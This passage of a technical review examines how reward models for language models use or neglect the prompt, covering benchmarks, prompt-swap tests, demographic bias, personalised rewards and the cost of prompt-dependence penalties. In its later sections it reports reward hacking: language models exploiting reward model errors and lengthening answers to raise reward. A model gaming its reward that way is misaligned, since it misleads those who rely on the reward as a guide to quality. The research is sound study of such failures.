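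In their experiments, best-of-500 selection within prompts nevertheless improved. The gains were largest when the two responses to each prompt were the middle-ranked ones out of ten, whose labels would otherwise be close to random. The advantage mostly disappeared when the pair was the best and the worst of the ten.

All of these experiments used an existing reward model as the annotator and the same kind of score to compare the methods. If that reward model was trained on ordinary pairs, its training did not determine its prompt offsets, so some of the cross-prompt labels may reflect arbitrary differences between prompts. Human annotators would not have this problem, but they would have to judge, for example, whether a recipe is better as a recipe than a piece of tax advice is as tax advice.

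## Tests that keep the responses and change the prompt

RewardBench, like most public benchmarks for reward models, shows each pair of responses under a single prompt. Such a benchmark can't detect prompt neglect, because a model that scores responses without using the prompt can rank every pair the same way as one that uses it. The two models can also have the same Bradley-Terry loss.

A scorer can also do surprisingly well without relevant information. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 2,830 questions twice, once to meet a particular user's criteria and once to avoid them. They then showed judges the question and the responses, but not the user's profile. Gemini-3-Flash, a language model from Google, still picked the preferred response in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between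 what these users wanted and what most people want. Human raters also scored the rejected responses 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale.

A test for prompt neglect has to pair the same two responses with two prompts that require opposite rankings. A model whose margin never changes ranks the responses correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under the other, so its accuracy is exactly 50%.

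### Four responses and a prompt to suit each

RMGAP, the benchmark that includes the two explanations of "armed robbery", extends this idea to sets of four responses. Zhou and Li began with 3,371 questions and tasks from public datasets. For each one, they chose four style profiles, which set a level from one to five for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Any two profiles differ by at least eight levels in total across these five traits. Language models wrote a response to fit each profile. A language model then compared the four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice. Each new prompt also has two paraphrases, so each set has four responses and 12 prompts.

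Language models also reviewed the results, and Zhou and Li inspected a random 20% by hand. They checked mathematics and code for correctness, so that the ranking should depend only on style. The final benchmark has 1,097 sets.

Under each prompt, a reward model should score the intended response above each of the other three. The looser measure counts these comparisons separately, while the stricter one requires the model to get all three right. A model that ignores the prompt gives each response the same score under every prompt, so it gets 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second, as random guessing does on average.

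| Model | Pairs | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Responses alone, or guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.33% | 45.28% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.68% | 39.26% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.01% | 25.15% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% |

Each pair appears under two prompts, each favouring a different response, as in Pitis and colleagues' data. The Skywork model must therefore have ranked at least 40% of pairs correctly under both prompts, and the Tulu model at least 25%. Both models' margins depend on the prompt, but for many pairs they don't change enough to reverse the ranking.

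These models are much better at recognising which prompt a response belongs to. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test with random wrong prompts, 99% of HelpSteer2 responses scored highest under their own prompt with both the Skywork model and URM, and 88% did with Tulu. The two tests use different data, but the contrast would be expected if the models detect relevance well and adapt their ranking of relevant responses less reliably.

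The paraphrases test whether a model's ranking stays the same when only the wording of the prompt changes. The Skywork model ranked all four responses in the same order under all three wordings in 57.95% of cases. This standard is demanding, since one swap between two nearly equal responses counts as a failure. But a model could meet it perfectly by ignoring the prompt, so high consistency is a good sign only if accuracy is also well above chance. Two models trained with DPO ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly, yet their consistency was between 56% and 59%, close to the Skywork model's. Qwen3-235B matched the Skywork model's accuracy but was consistent in only 16.34% of cases.

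A reward model can probably do well on RMGAP without understanding much about the reader. The prompt for the casual explanation of armed robbery is long and conversational, while the one for the legal definition is short and formal, so a model could match the style of the response to the style of the prompt. Language models wrote the responses and prompts and did most of the quality checks, so some of the remaining 30% may be ambiguous cases rather than mistakes. A human score on the same comparisons would help separate the two.

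### Scores under wrong, related and reworded prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested smaller changes to the prompt. For five of the six main reward models they studied, the average score fell by 3.2 to 3.7 standard deviations under a random wrong prompt, and by 1.8 to 2.6 under a prompt on a related task that asked for something else. The sixth, the Tulu model, fell by about 1.1 under both. Rewording the original prompt moved scores up or down by an average of only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations across all six models.

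Prompt offsets could produce some of these drops, but a control suggests they don't explain the matches between prompts and responses. When the researchers replaced every response with the same stock reply, the original prompt gave the highest score among five in 19% to 21% of cases, almost exactly the 20% expected by chance.

In conversations with several turns, removing everything before the user's last message changed scores by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average. This is compatible with the small loss of preference accuracy in Dou and colleagues' masked conversations, because scores can change without changing how responses rank. Omitting the marker that ends a response shrank the Skywork model's average drop under random prompts from 3.16 to 0.51, so a test with this formatting error could make a reward model look insensitive to its prompt.

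None of these figures measures the margin. The nearest evidence is a regression of differences in score on differences in human rating among responses to the same prompt. A slope of 0.39 means a response rated one standard deviation higher scores 0.39 standard deviations higher. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated the regression with one generic instruction in place of every prompt. All responses then share one prompt, so offsets cancel.

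| Reward model | HelpSteer, own prompt | HelpSteer, generic | HelpSteer2, own prompt | HelpSteer2, generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.39 | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 0.34 | −0.13 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.41 | −0.19 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
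| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Without the real prompt, the margins usually lose most of their connection with the ratings. The Tulu model keeps about three quarters of its slope on HelpSteer2, which suggests that an unusually large part of its margin doesn't depend on the prompt. It also has the smallest drop of the six models under wrong prompts, and a lower RMGAP score than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and URM.

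These results look more favourable than those of the prompt-swap experiment on QRM-Llama3-8B, where margins stayed centred on their original values. The two tests differ in models, data and measures. The choice of measure matters because a reward model that favours long answers can keep large margins under a generic prompt even when those margins no longer follow the ratings. The two slopes that are clearly below zero are harder to explain. Perhaps the more closely a response answers its original question, the less it fits an instruction that doesn't include that question.

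The reward model with the largest drop under wrong prompts is not necessarily the best one for selecting data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had nine scorers each pick the top 30% of HelpSteer responses across all prompts. The scorer with the largest drop selected responses whose average helpfulness was 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best scorer's, on a scale from 0 to 4. This loss is noticeable because the averages for the six main reward models ranged only from 3.20 to 3.33. Most responses in such a pool already answer their prompts, so a strong penalty for irrelevance has little effect.

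### When better rankings lead to worse selections

Selecting data across prompts also depends on the prompt offset, which has no effect on rankings within a prompt. In a training experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the squared error between scores and ratings into two terms. The first depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. The second is

(average score for the prompt − average rating for the prompt)².

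They trained one variant with both terms, one with the average ratings shuffled among the prompts, and one without the second term. The variant without the second term had the best preference accuracy within prompts, but it selected responses with lower ratings than the variant with the correct averages did. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, its accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 75.3% for the variant with the correct averages, and the average rating of the responses it selected was 3.23, compared with 3.35. The ordering was the same with a smaller model.

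For example, suppose the two responses to one prompt have ratings of 4 and 3, and the two responses to another have ratings of 2 and 1. If a model scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the two highest-scoring responses both come from the first prompt, and their average rating is 3.5. If the scores are instead 1 and 0 under each prompt, the margins are unchanged, but the top two now include one response from each prompt, and their average rating falls to 3.

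The three trained networks differed in how they ranked some pairs as well as in their offsets. A second experiment isolates the offset. For six released reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt from each response's score. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The offsets evidently contained useful information about which prompts had good answers.

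### The same answer for a different user

Some changes to the prompt should not change how a reward model ranks responses. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender of a person they mention, such as a request for cooking instructions from a Black or a white user. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt from a small language model and used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B to score every response under both versions. They kept only responses without demographic words that would need swapping, so the response text was identical under both prompts.

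The reward model gave higher scores under the white and male versions. The size of the difference depended on which version the response was written for:

| Average change in score | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| Response written for the white or male prompt | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Response written for the Black or female prompt | +0.153 | +0.088 |
| Constant shift (average of the two) | 0.24 | 0.23 |
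| Own-prompt bonus (half the difference) | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The constant shift is a difference in prompt offset, so it cancels in GRPO. It could still do harm if someone used the scores to filter data across prompts, because more responses to the white and male versions would pass.

The own-prompt bonus does not cancel out of the margin. When the prompt changes from the Black version to the white one, the average margin between a response written for the white prompt and one written for the Black prompt moves by 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178 towards the first. The corresponding figure for gender is 0.291. Starting from a tie, these modest shifts would raise the Bradley-Terry probability to 0.54 for race and 0.57 for gender. But reinforcement learning can accumulate a small preference over many updates, and it does so in opposite directions under the two prompts.

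Demir and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter language model on such pairs with GRPO and this reward model. They took the responses written for each group, swapped any demographic words to match the other group, and scored both sets under the same prompt. Before training, the two sets scored almost equally, but afterwards the responses written for the group in the prompt scored clearly higher. Penalising this gap during training kept the scores much closer and retained most of the gain in helpfulness. None of the remedies they tried completely prevented bias from growing.

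This study uses the reward model with the highest pairwise score on RMGAP, which rewards adapting to an audience. Here, a similar tendency leads the model to favour different cooking advice for people of different races. More prompt dependence would not help unless the model also learned which details of the prompt are relevant.

### Past choices that should change the ranking

Personalised reward models can fail to change their rankings when they should. They receive examples of a user's earlier choices along with the new prompt, and two users with opposite tastes should often get opposite rankings. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained such models and then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the examples without changing any of the responses. Of the predictions that had been correct, 85.95% stayed the same after the swap.

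The models did use the examples. On one dataset, a small Qwen model reached 97.06% accuracy on its training pairs with the examples and 48.44% without them. But on new pairs, its accuracy with the examples was 53.33%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used shortcuts such as which questions a user had asked before. A network can use a list of past questions to identify a user and memorise that user's labels, but the list doesn't show what the user likes. This model could rate highly on a measure of shared information between the prompt and the score, even though its margins barely respond to the part of the prompt that matters.

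Their remedy, P-TTT, writes the choices into the network instead of leaving it to interpret them. For each past pair, it adds

η × v × (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

to a weight matrix in selected layers. Here k is the network's internal activity at the end of a response, v is a direction linked to higher scores, and η sets the size of the change. A new response gains score if its internal activity resembles that of responses the user chose. Swapping all the labels reverses the sign of every update. In a simplified network with one such layer, Wang and colleagues prove that this exactly reverses the effect on the margin.

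If the margin is M before the updates and the user's history adds u, the swap changes the margin from M + u to M − u. With u = 1, the swap reverses the ranking if M = 0.5 (the margin goes from 1.5 to −0.5) but not if M = 2 (it goes from 3 to 1). In the experiments, 77.81% of initially correct predictions changed after the swap, compared with 14.05% for the earlier models. Accuracy on new pairs rose from 53.33% to 75.40% on the dataset above and from 60.46% to 64.00% on another.

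The proof guarantees that the margin responds to the labels, but the response may still be incorrect. Users with opposite tastes may both prefer the correct answer to 17 + 25, so the ideal share of reversed predictions is below 100%. The users are also simulated, in some datasets through criteria for response quality and in others through combinations of existing reward models. Real people's choices are likely to be less regular.

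### Which changes should move the margin

Demir and colleagues sort their prompt pairs into three classes. In "invariant" pairs, the answer should stay the same. In "dependent" pairs, the demographic detail changes what a correct answer contains, as when a user asks for notable female or male film-makers, or when a health risk differs between groups. In "agnostic" pairs, the answer can reasonably stay the same or change, as with advice before a blind date. The same distinction applies to other changes to the prompt.

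| Change to the prompt | What the margin should do |
|---|---|
| New wording, same request | Stay about the same |
| Different audience, purpose or requested format | Move if one response suits the new request better |
| Opposite past choices by the user | Move on matters of taste, but not on arithmetic |
| Demographic detail irrelevant to the task | Stay the same |
| Demographic detail that changes the correct answer | Move towards the response that is now correct |
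| Unrelated prompt | Often shrink towards zero, with exceptions such as harmful responses |

The correct change in the margin also depends on the pair of responses. If the prompt asks for one sentence instead of a full explanation, the margin between a long and a short answer should change, but the margin between a true and a false one-sentence answer should hardly change.

People will disagree about some of the labels, especially about which demographic details are relevant, as Demir and colleagues acknowledge. Leaving the changes unlabelled doesn't avoid the judgement, because a training method that rewards every change in the margin, or penalises every change, treats the cooking request and the film-maker request alike.

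## What prompt-dependence penalties cost in preference accuracy

A reward model whose margins depend more on the prompt usually gives less weight to features of the responses. Some of those features predict the labels well, so preference accuracy may fall. The fall matters more if the same features also predict preferences well in new data.

### Two cues and one accuracy

Suppose a reward model can use two cues to predict which of two responses a labeller preferred. One is length, a response-only cue that is right for 80% of pairs. The other is how well each response fits the format the prompt asks for, which is right for 70%. The two responses are equally likely to be preferred, and the cues are independent given the label, so each cue is equally reliable whether the other is right or wrong.

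| Length cue | Prompt cue | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56% |
| Right | Wrong | 24% |
| Wrong | Right | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6% |

The cues conflict in 38% of pairs, including 24% where length is right. The best predictor therefore follows length whenever they conflict. Its accuracy is 56% + 24% = 80%, the same as using length alone.

The prompt cue changes only the predictor's confidence. The best margin is the sum of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the direction of the length cue and log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the direction of the prompt cue. When the cues agree, the margin is 2.23 and the predictor is right with probability 0.90. When they conflict, the margin is 0.54 and the probability is 0.63. The average Bradley-Terry loss falls from 0.500 with length alone to 0.447 with both cues.

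Accuracy therefore can't show whether a reward model uses the prompt, but the loss can. The loss difference of 0.053 nats, or 0.077 bits, is the information the prompt cue adds about the preference beyond the length cue. An easy test would be to compare the held-out loss of models trained with and without the prompt, although overconfidence also raises the loss.

This predictor would still fail a test that reverses the preference between the same two responses. Changing the prompt moves its margin between 2.23 and 0.54, but the margin stays positive and the ranking never changes, so the predictor would get exactly half of the reversed pairs right.

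Real cues vary in strength. When two responses have almost the same length, the prompt cue can determine the ranking, and using it raises accuracy a little. That would fit the result of Li and colleagues, whose reward models lost only 1.2 points on average when trained and tested without images.

### When the response-only cue stops working

Removing the length cue lowers accuracy on the original data from 80% to 70%. On new data, the predictor that uses both cues still follows length whenever the two conflict, so its accuracy equals the length cue's reliability on that data.

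| Reliability of the length cue in new data | Both cues | Prompt cue only |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 20% | 20% | 70% |

The two predictors are equally accurate when length correctly predicts the preferred response in 70% of pairs. This would happen, for example, if length were uninformative in a third of the new pairs and the rest resembled the training data. If length is uninformative in all the pairs, the two-cue predictor has a loss of 0.80, worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing, because its predictions are still confident.

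The last row is plausible. *CARMO* (2024), which proposes generating evaluation criteria for each prompt, gives the example of bullet points, which may be common in good answers in the training data. In a new domain such as complex proofs, their correlation with quality can vanish or reverse.

### When a penalty does harm

The first cue in this calculation could be correct arithmetic instead of length. Correct arithmetic would probably stay about 80% reliable in new data, so removing it would lower accuracy by 10 points everywhere. The training labels could be identical in both cases, so a developer can't tell which case applies from the training loss or from accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source. Telling them apart requires outside knowledge or an experiment that changes the feature and leaves the rest of the response alone.

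A penalty also lowers accuracy if the prompt sensitivity it adds is noise. Suppose the margin gains or loses 1 point depending on some irrelevant detail of the prompt. When the cues agree, the margin is 2.23, so the ranking stays the same. When they conflict, the margin is only 0.54, so the noise determines the ranking and the predictor's accuracy on these pairs falls from 63% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, even though the margin depends more on the prompt.

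The effect on accuracy also depends on the penalty's strength. If a penalty shrinks the contribution of length by less than 39%, length still outweighs the prompt cue whenever the two conflict, and accuracy doesn't change. Beyond that point the prompt cue outweighs length, and accuracy drops to 70%. The same happens if a method leaves length alone but inflates the prompt cue's contribution to more than 1.64 times its correct size. If the cues varied in strength, the decline would be gradual. But in this example, a penalty too weak to reduce accuracy on the original data also doesn't improve accuracy on new data, because it reverses no rankings in either.

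### How results change with the strength of the penalty

AttnRM has two coefficients, λ for the strength of attention to the prompt and μ for its evenness. Dou and colleagues varied each while holding the other at its chosen value, trained language models with the resulting reward models, and had GPT-4o compare the outputs with those from the standard reward model. Win rates leave out ties:

| Coefficient and test prompts | Chosen value | Smallest and largest values |
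|---|---|---|
| λ, in-distribution | 63.8% at 0.5 | 57% to 58% at 0.01 and 2 |
| λ, out-of-distribution | 65.1% at 0.5 | 55% to 58% at 0.01 and 2 |
| μ, in-distribution | 63.8% at 0.2 | 55% to 59% at 0.01 and 1 |
| μ, out-of-distribution | 65.1% at 0.2 | 61% to 62% at 0.01 and 1 |

Every setting beat the standard reward model, and the middle values did best. We would expect this pattern if weak penalties do little and strong ones interfere with learning the preferences. However, the standard error is again roughly five points, so the best value is uncertain. The results are also win rates for language models, which don't measure the reward model's preference accuracy. That accuracy could have fallen while the language model improved.

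*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* reports preference accuracy directly for CARP. It gives these RewardBench results for different values of k, the weight of the extra term:

| Model and k | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, 0 | 97.77% | 54.82% | 83.24% | 66.18% | 72.46% |
| 2B, 4,000 | 98.04% | 54.82% | 81.62% | 65.41% | 71.73% |
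| 2B, 16,000 | 97.21% | 58.11% | 79.73% | 68.83% | 73.30% |
| 2B, 32,000 | 96.93% | 58.99% | 79.05% | 71.56% | 74.54% |
| 2B, 64,000 | 93.30% | 62.72% | 77.43% | 72.47% | 74.70% |
| 9B, 0 | 96.37% | 63.37% | 89.73% | 82.88% | 83.22% |
| 9B, 4,000 | 96.65% | 61.40% | 89.59% | 83.16% | 83.04% |
| 9B, 16,000 | 96.37% | 62.94% | 89.32% | 88.26% | 85.63% |
| 9B, 32,000 | 96.09% | 66.23% | 89.50% | 88.40% | 86.20% |
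| 9B, 64,000 | 94.69% | 68.86% | 88.24% | 89.87% | 86.83% |

Overall accuracy is still rising at the largest k, so the experiment doesn't show where the penalty becomes too strong. Accuracy does fall in some categories, however. In the smaller model, Chat falls by 4.5 points (only 16 pairs) and Safety by 5.8, while Chat Hard rises by 7.9. The Safety loss is the known problem with refusals. The opposite changes in Chat and Chat Hard would fit the two-cue example if the features that ordinary training relies on work well for Chat pairs and badly for Chat Hard pairs, many of which contain a fluent answer to the wrong request.

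CARP also limits the loss of preference accuracy by adding the extra term only in the second of two passes over the data, after the reward model has learned the ordinary preferences.

With the threshold τ set to 0, CARP's extra term applies only to pairs where the decoder agrees with the label, so it requires wider margins on some pairs but never discounts a label. The two-billion-parameter model still reached 73.94% accuracy, compared with 72.46% for ordinary training and 74.54% at the best threshold. About 70% of the improvement therefore remains without any discounting, which suggests that discounting misleading labels explains little of the gain.

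DARM adds prompt dependence instead of penalising a feature, so the risk in the two-cue example is that too large a weight could inflate the prompt cue past 1.64 times its correct size. Liu and colleagues also tested how DARM's key parameters affect performance. The most useful comparison would be preference accuracy at each weight, both in-distribution and on pairs whose correct ranking changes with the prompt. If in-distribution accuracy fell while accuracy on those pairs stayed flat, the added sensitivity to the prompt would be noise.

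DIR has the clearest trade-off, since its tenfold stronger penalty helped on hard RM-Bench pairs and hurt nearly as much on easy ones.

### Where a cost would appear

The cost of losing a useful cue should appear on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data, where the cue still works. The methods differ in whether their papers report this:

| Method | Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source |
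|---|---|
| AttnRM | Only for the standard model, about 72% on HH |
| Prioritised training | None, RewardBench only |
| CARP | None, RewardBench and rewritten responses only |
| DARM | Higher than strong baselines |
| CROME | 74.00%, against 74.60% for ordinary training |

CROME's result is the most informative of these, because the loss is small beside its gain of about six points on RewardBench.

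The missing figures matter most for prioritised training. On held-out pairs from Mao and colleagues' length-biased dataset, a model that only counts words would be right about 80% of the time. Prioritised training might well be less accurate, which would not mean the method had failed, but the size of the shortfall would show how much predictive power it gives up.

Gains on other datasets may have nothing to do with the prompt, because many changes to training improve generalisation without involving it. The best comparison comes from Dou and colleagues. On four out-of-distribution test sets, AttnRM gained 1.94 points, WARM gained 1.25, and LSAM, which softens the training labels to reduce the effect of annotation errors, gained 0.97. General regularisation can therefore achieve between half and two thirds of AttnRM's improvement.

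The combinations suggest that these gains overlap. If AttnRM and WARM fixed unrelated problems, their combined gain might be about 3.2 points, but it was 2.1. AttnRM with LSAM also gained about 2.1 points, compared with an expected 2.9. Perhaps attention to the prompt and general regularisation reduce some of the same errors, or perhaps noisy test labels limit further improvement.

The CARP experiments omit WARM because it requires training several models. Their only baselines are ordinary training and RRM, as in the experiments on prioritised training. Since RRM also changes how the model uses the prompt, neither comparison shows how much a general regulariser would have gained.

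The pattern of gains can help separate the explanations. Replacing a response-only cue with a prompt-dependent one should leave accuracy flat or lower on the training source, raise it where the old cue fails and lower it where the old cue still works. General regularisation can raise accuracy everywhere by reducing overfitting. DARM's reported improvement both in-distribution and out-of-distribution looks more like regularisation, but ordinary training may not have learned the prompt cue properly, in which case learning it better could also help everywhere. A test with reversed preferences would distinguish the two, because reducing overfitting alone gives little reason to expect many more reversals.

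### Whether preference accuracy is the right measure

A small loss of accuracy would matter less if accuracy were a poor guide to the language model that a reward model produces. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that accuracy misses something important, the size of the margins. They measure size by the reward variance, which for a given prompt is

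variance = ½ × average of [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²,

where y and y′ are two responses that the language model would generate. The expression in brackets is the reward margin, so prompt offsets cancel.

They prove that the time reinforcement learning needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to (reward variance)^(−1/3), other things being equal. Dividing the variance by eight doubles this lower bound. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be extremely slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the language model is likely to produce. Conversely, training can be fast with a reward model that scores one good response far above everything else, even if it gets every other comparison wrong, provided the language model sometimes produces that response.

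To test this, Razin and colleagues treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of a response. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of pairs from UltraFeedback and pairs written by the language model they wanted to improve. They built a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's margins without changing its rankings. Four of the six show the pattern:

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
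|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect rankings, compressed margins | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes over the data, one of the trained reward models did better than ArmoRM's own scores. With longer training, though, true quality levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could decline as the language model exploited their errors.

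After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. Averaging variance with accuracy on both kinds of response raised the correlation to 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial one strongly affects them. Variance and accuracy on the language model's own responses rank the five trained models in the same order, so the experiment can't separate their effects among those models. It does show that accuracy on responses the language model didn't write can be a misleading guide to the gain in true quality.

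High variance doesn't guarantee quality either. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model tested and produced the largest increase in its own reward. But it was inaccurate, and true quality didn't rise to match. A reward model with a strong preference for length could have the same problem.

If a prompt-dependence penalty shrinks reward margins, it can slow the language model's training, an effect that accuracy doesn't measure. In the two-cue example, removing the length cue reduces the average squared margin from 3.20 to 0.72. If pairs from the language model behaved in the same way and nobody rescaled the rewards, the lower bound on training time would rise by about 65%. Rescaling can fix this only if it uses the spread of scores within each prompt. Suppose responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1 and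 the prompt offsets have a standard deviation of 3. Dividing all scores by their overall standard deviation, about 3.2, cuts the variance within each prompt to a tenth, so a training method that adds offsets can slow learning even though the offsets never change a ranking.

Unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the candidate responses. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. Preference accuracy is thus a better measure for best-of-N than for reinforcement learning, provided that the test responses resemble the candidates.

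### Which errors matter

Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up from the same group, divide reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. In the simplest case they analyse, training pushes a response's probability up or down at a rate that depends on

π(y) × [r(y) − average reward],

where π(y) is the current probability of the response. A mediocre response with a probability of 0.4 and a reward 0.2 above average gets a push of 0.08. An excellent one with a probability of 0.02 and a reward 0.8 above average gets only 0.016. The language model may therefore settle on the mediocre response for a long time, and a reward model that wrongly gives it a low score can speed up learning.

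Some failures to use the prompt probably matter much more than others, because an error on a response that the language model almost never produces has little effect. A competent language model rarely answers a tax question with a bread recipe, so a wrong score for that answer is nearly harmless. A padded, generic answer is far more likely, and overrating it harms training. Extra accuracy on mismatched responses may do little for reinforcement learning unless it also improves how the reward model ranks relevant ones.

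Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build accuracy metrics that account for how harmful each error is. Across three model families, these metrics usually predicted the quality of the trained language model better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Other studies suggest that preference accuracy can predict a language model's performance well when the test pairs require the judgements that the model will need. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained language models with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the language models' performance, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark for cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on their personalised benchmark predicted the results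 of best-of-N and PPO better than accuracy on other benchmarks did.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found RewardBench useful overall, but a reward model with a higher score did not always produce a better language model. The language model raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while response lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. A response-only shortcut can matter more in reinforcement learning than a benchmark score suggests, because the language model can exploit it repeatedly.

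*R-Align* (2026) studied judges that write an explanation before giving a verdict. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, the accuracy of their verdicts correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the language models they trained, while a score that also checks the explanation correlated at 0.95. The verdict accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and a range that narrow makes a weak correlation more likely. These judges also differ from reward models that return a single score. Still, the result fits the two-cue example, in which a predictor can be right 80% of the time by following a cue that may be useless in the next dataset.
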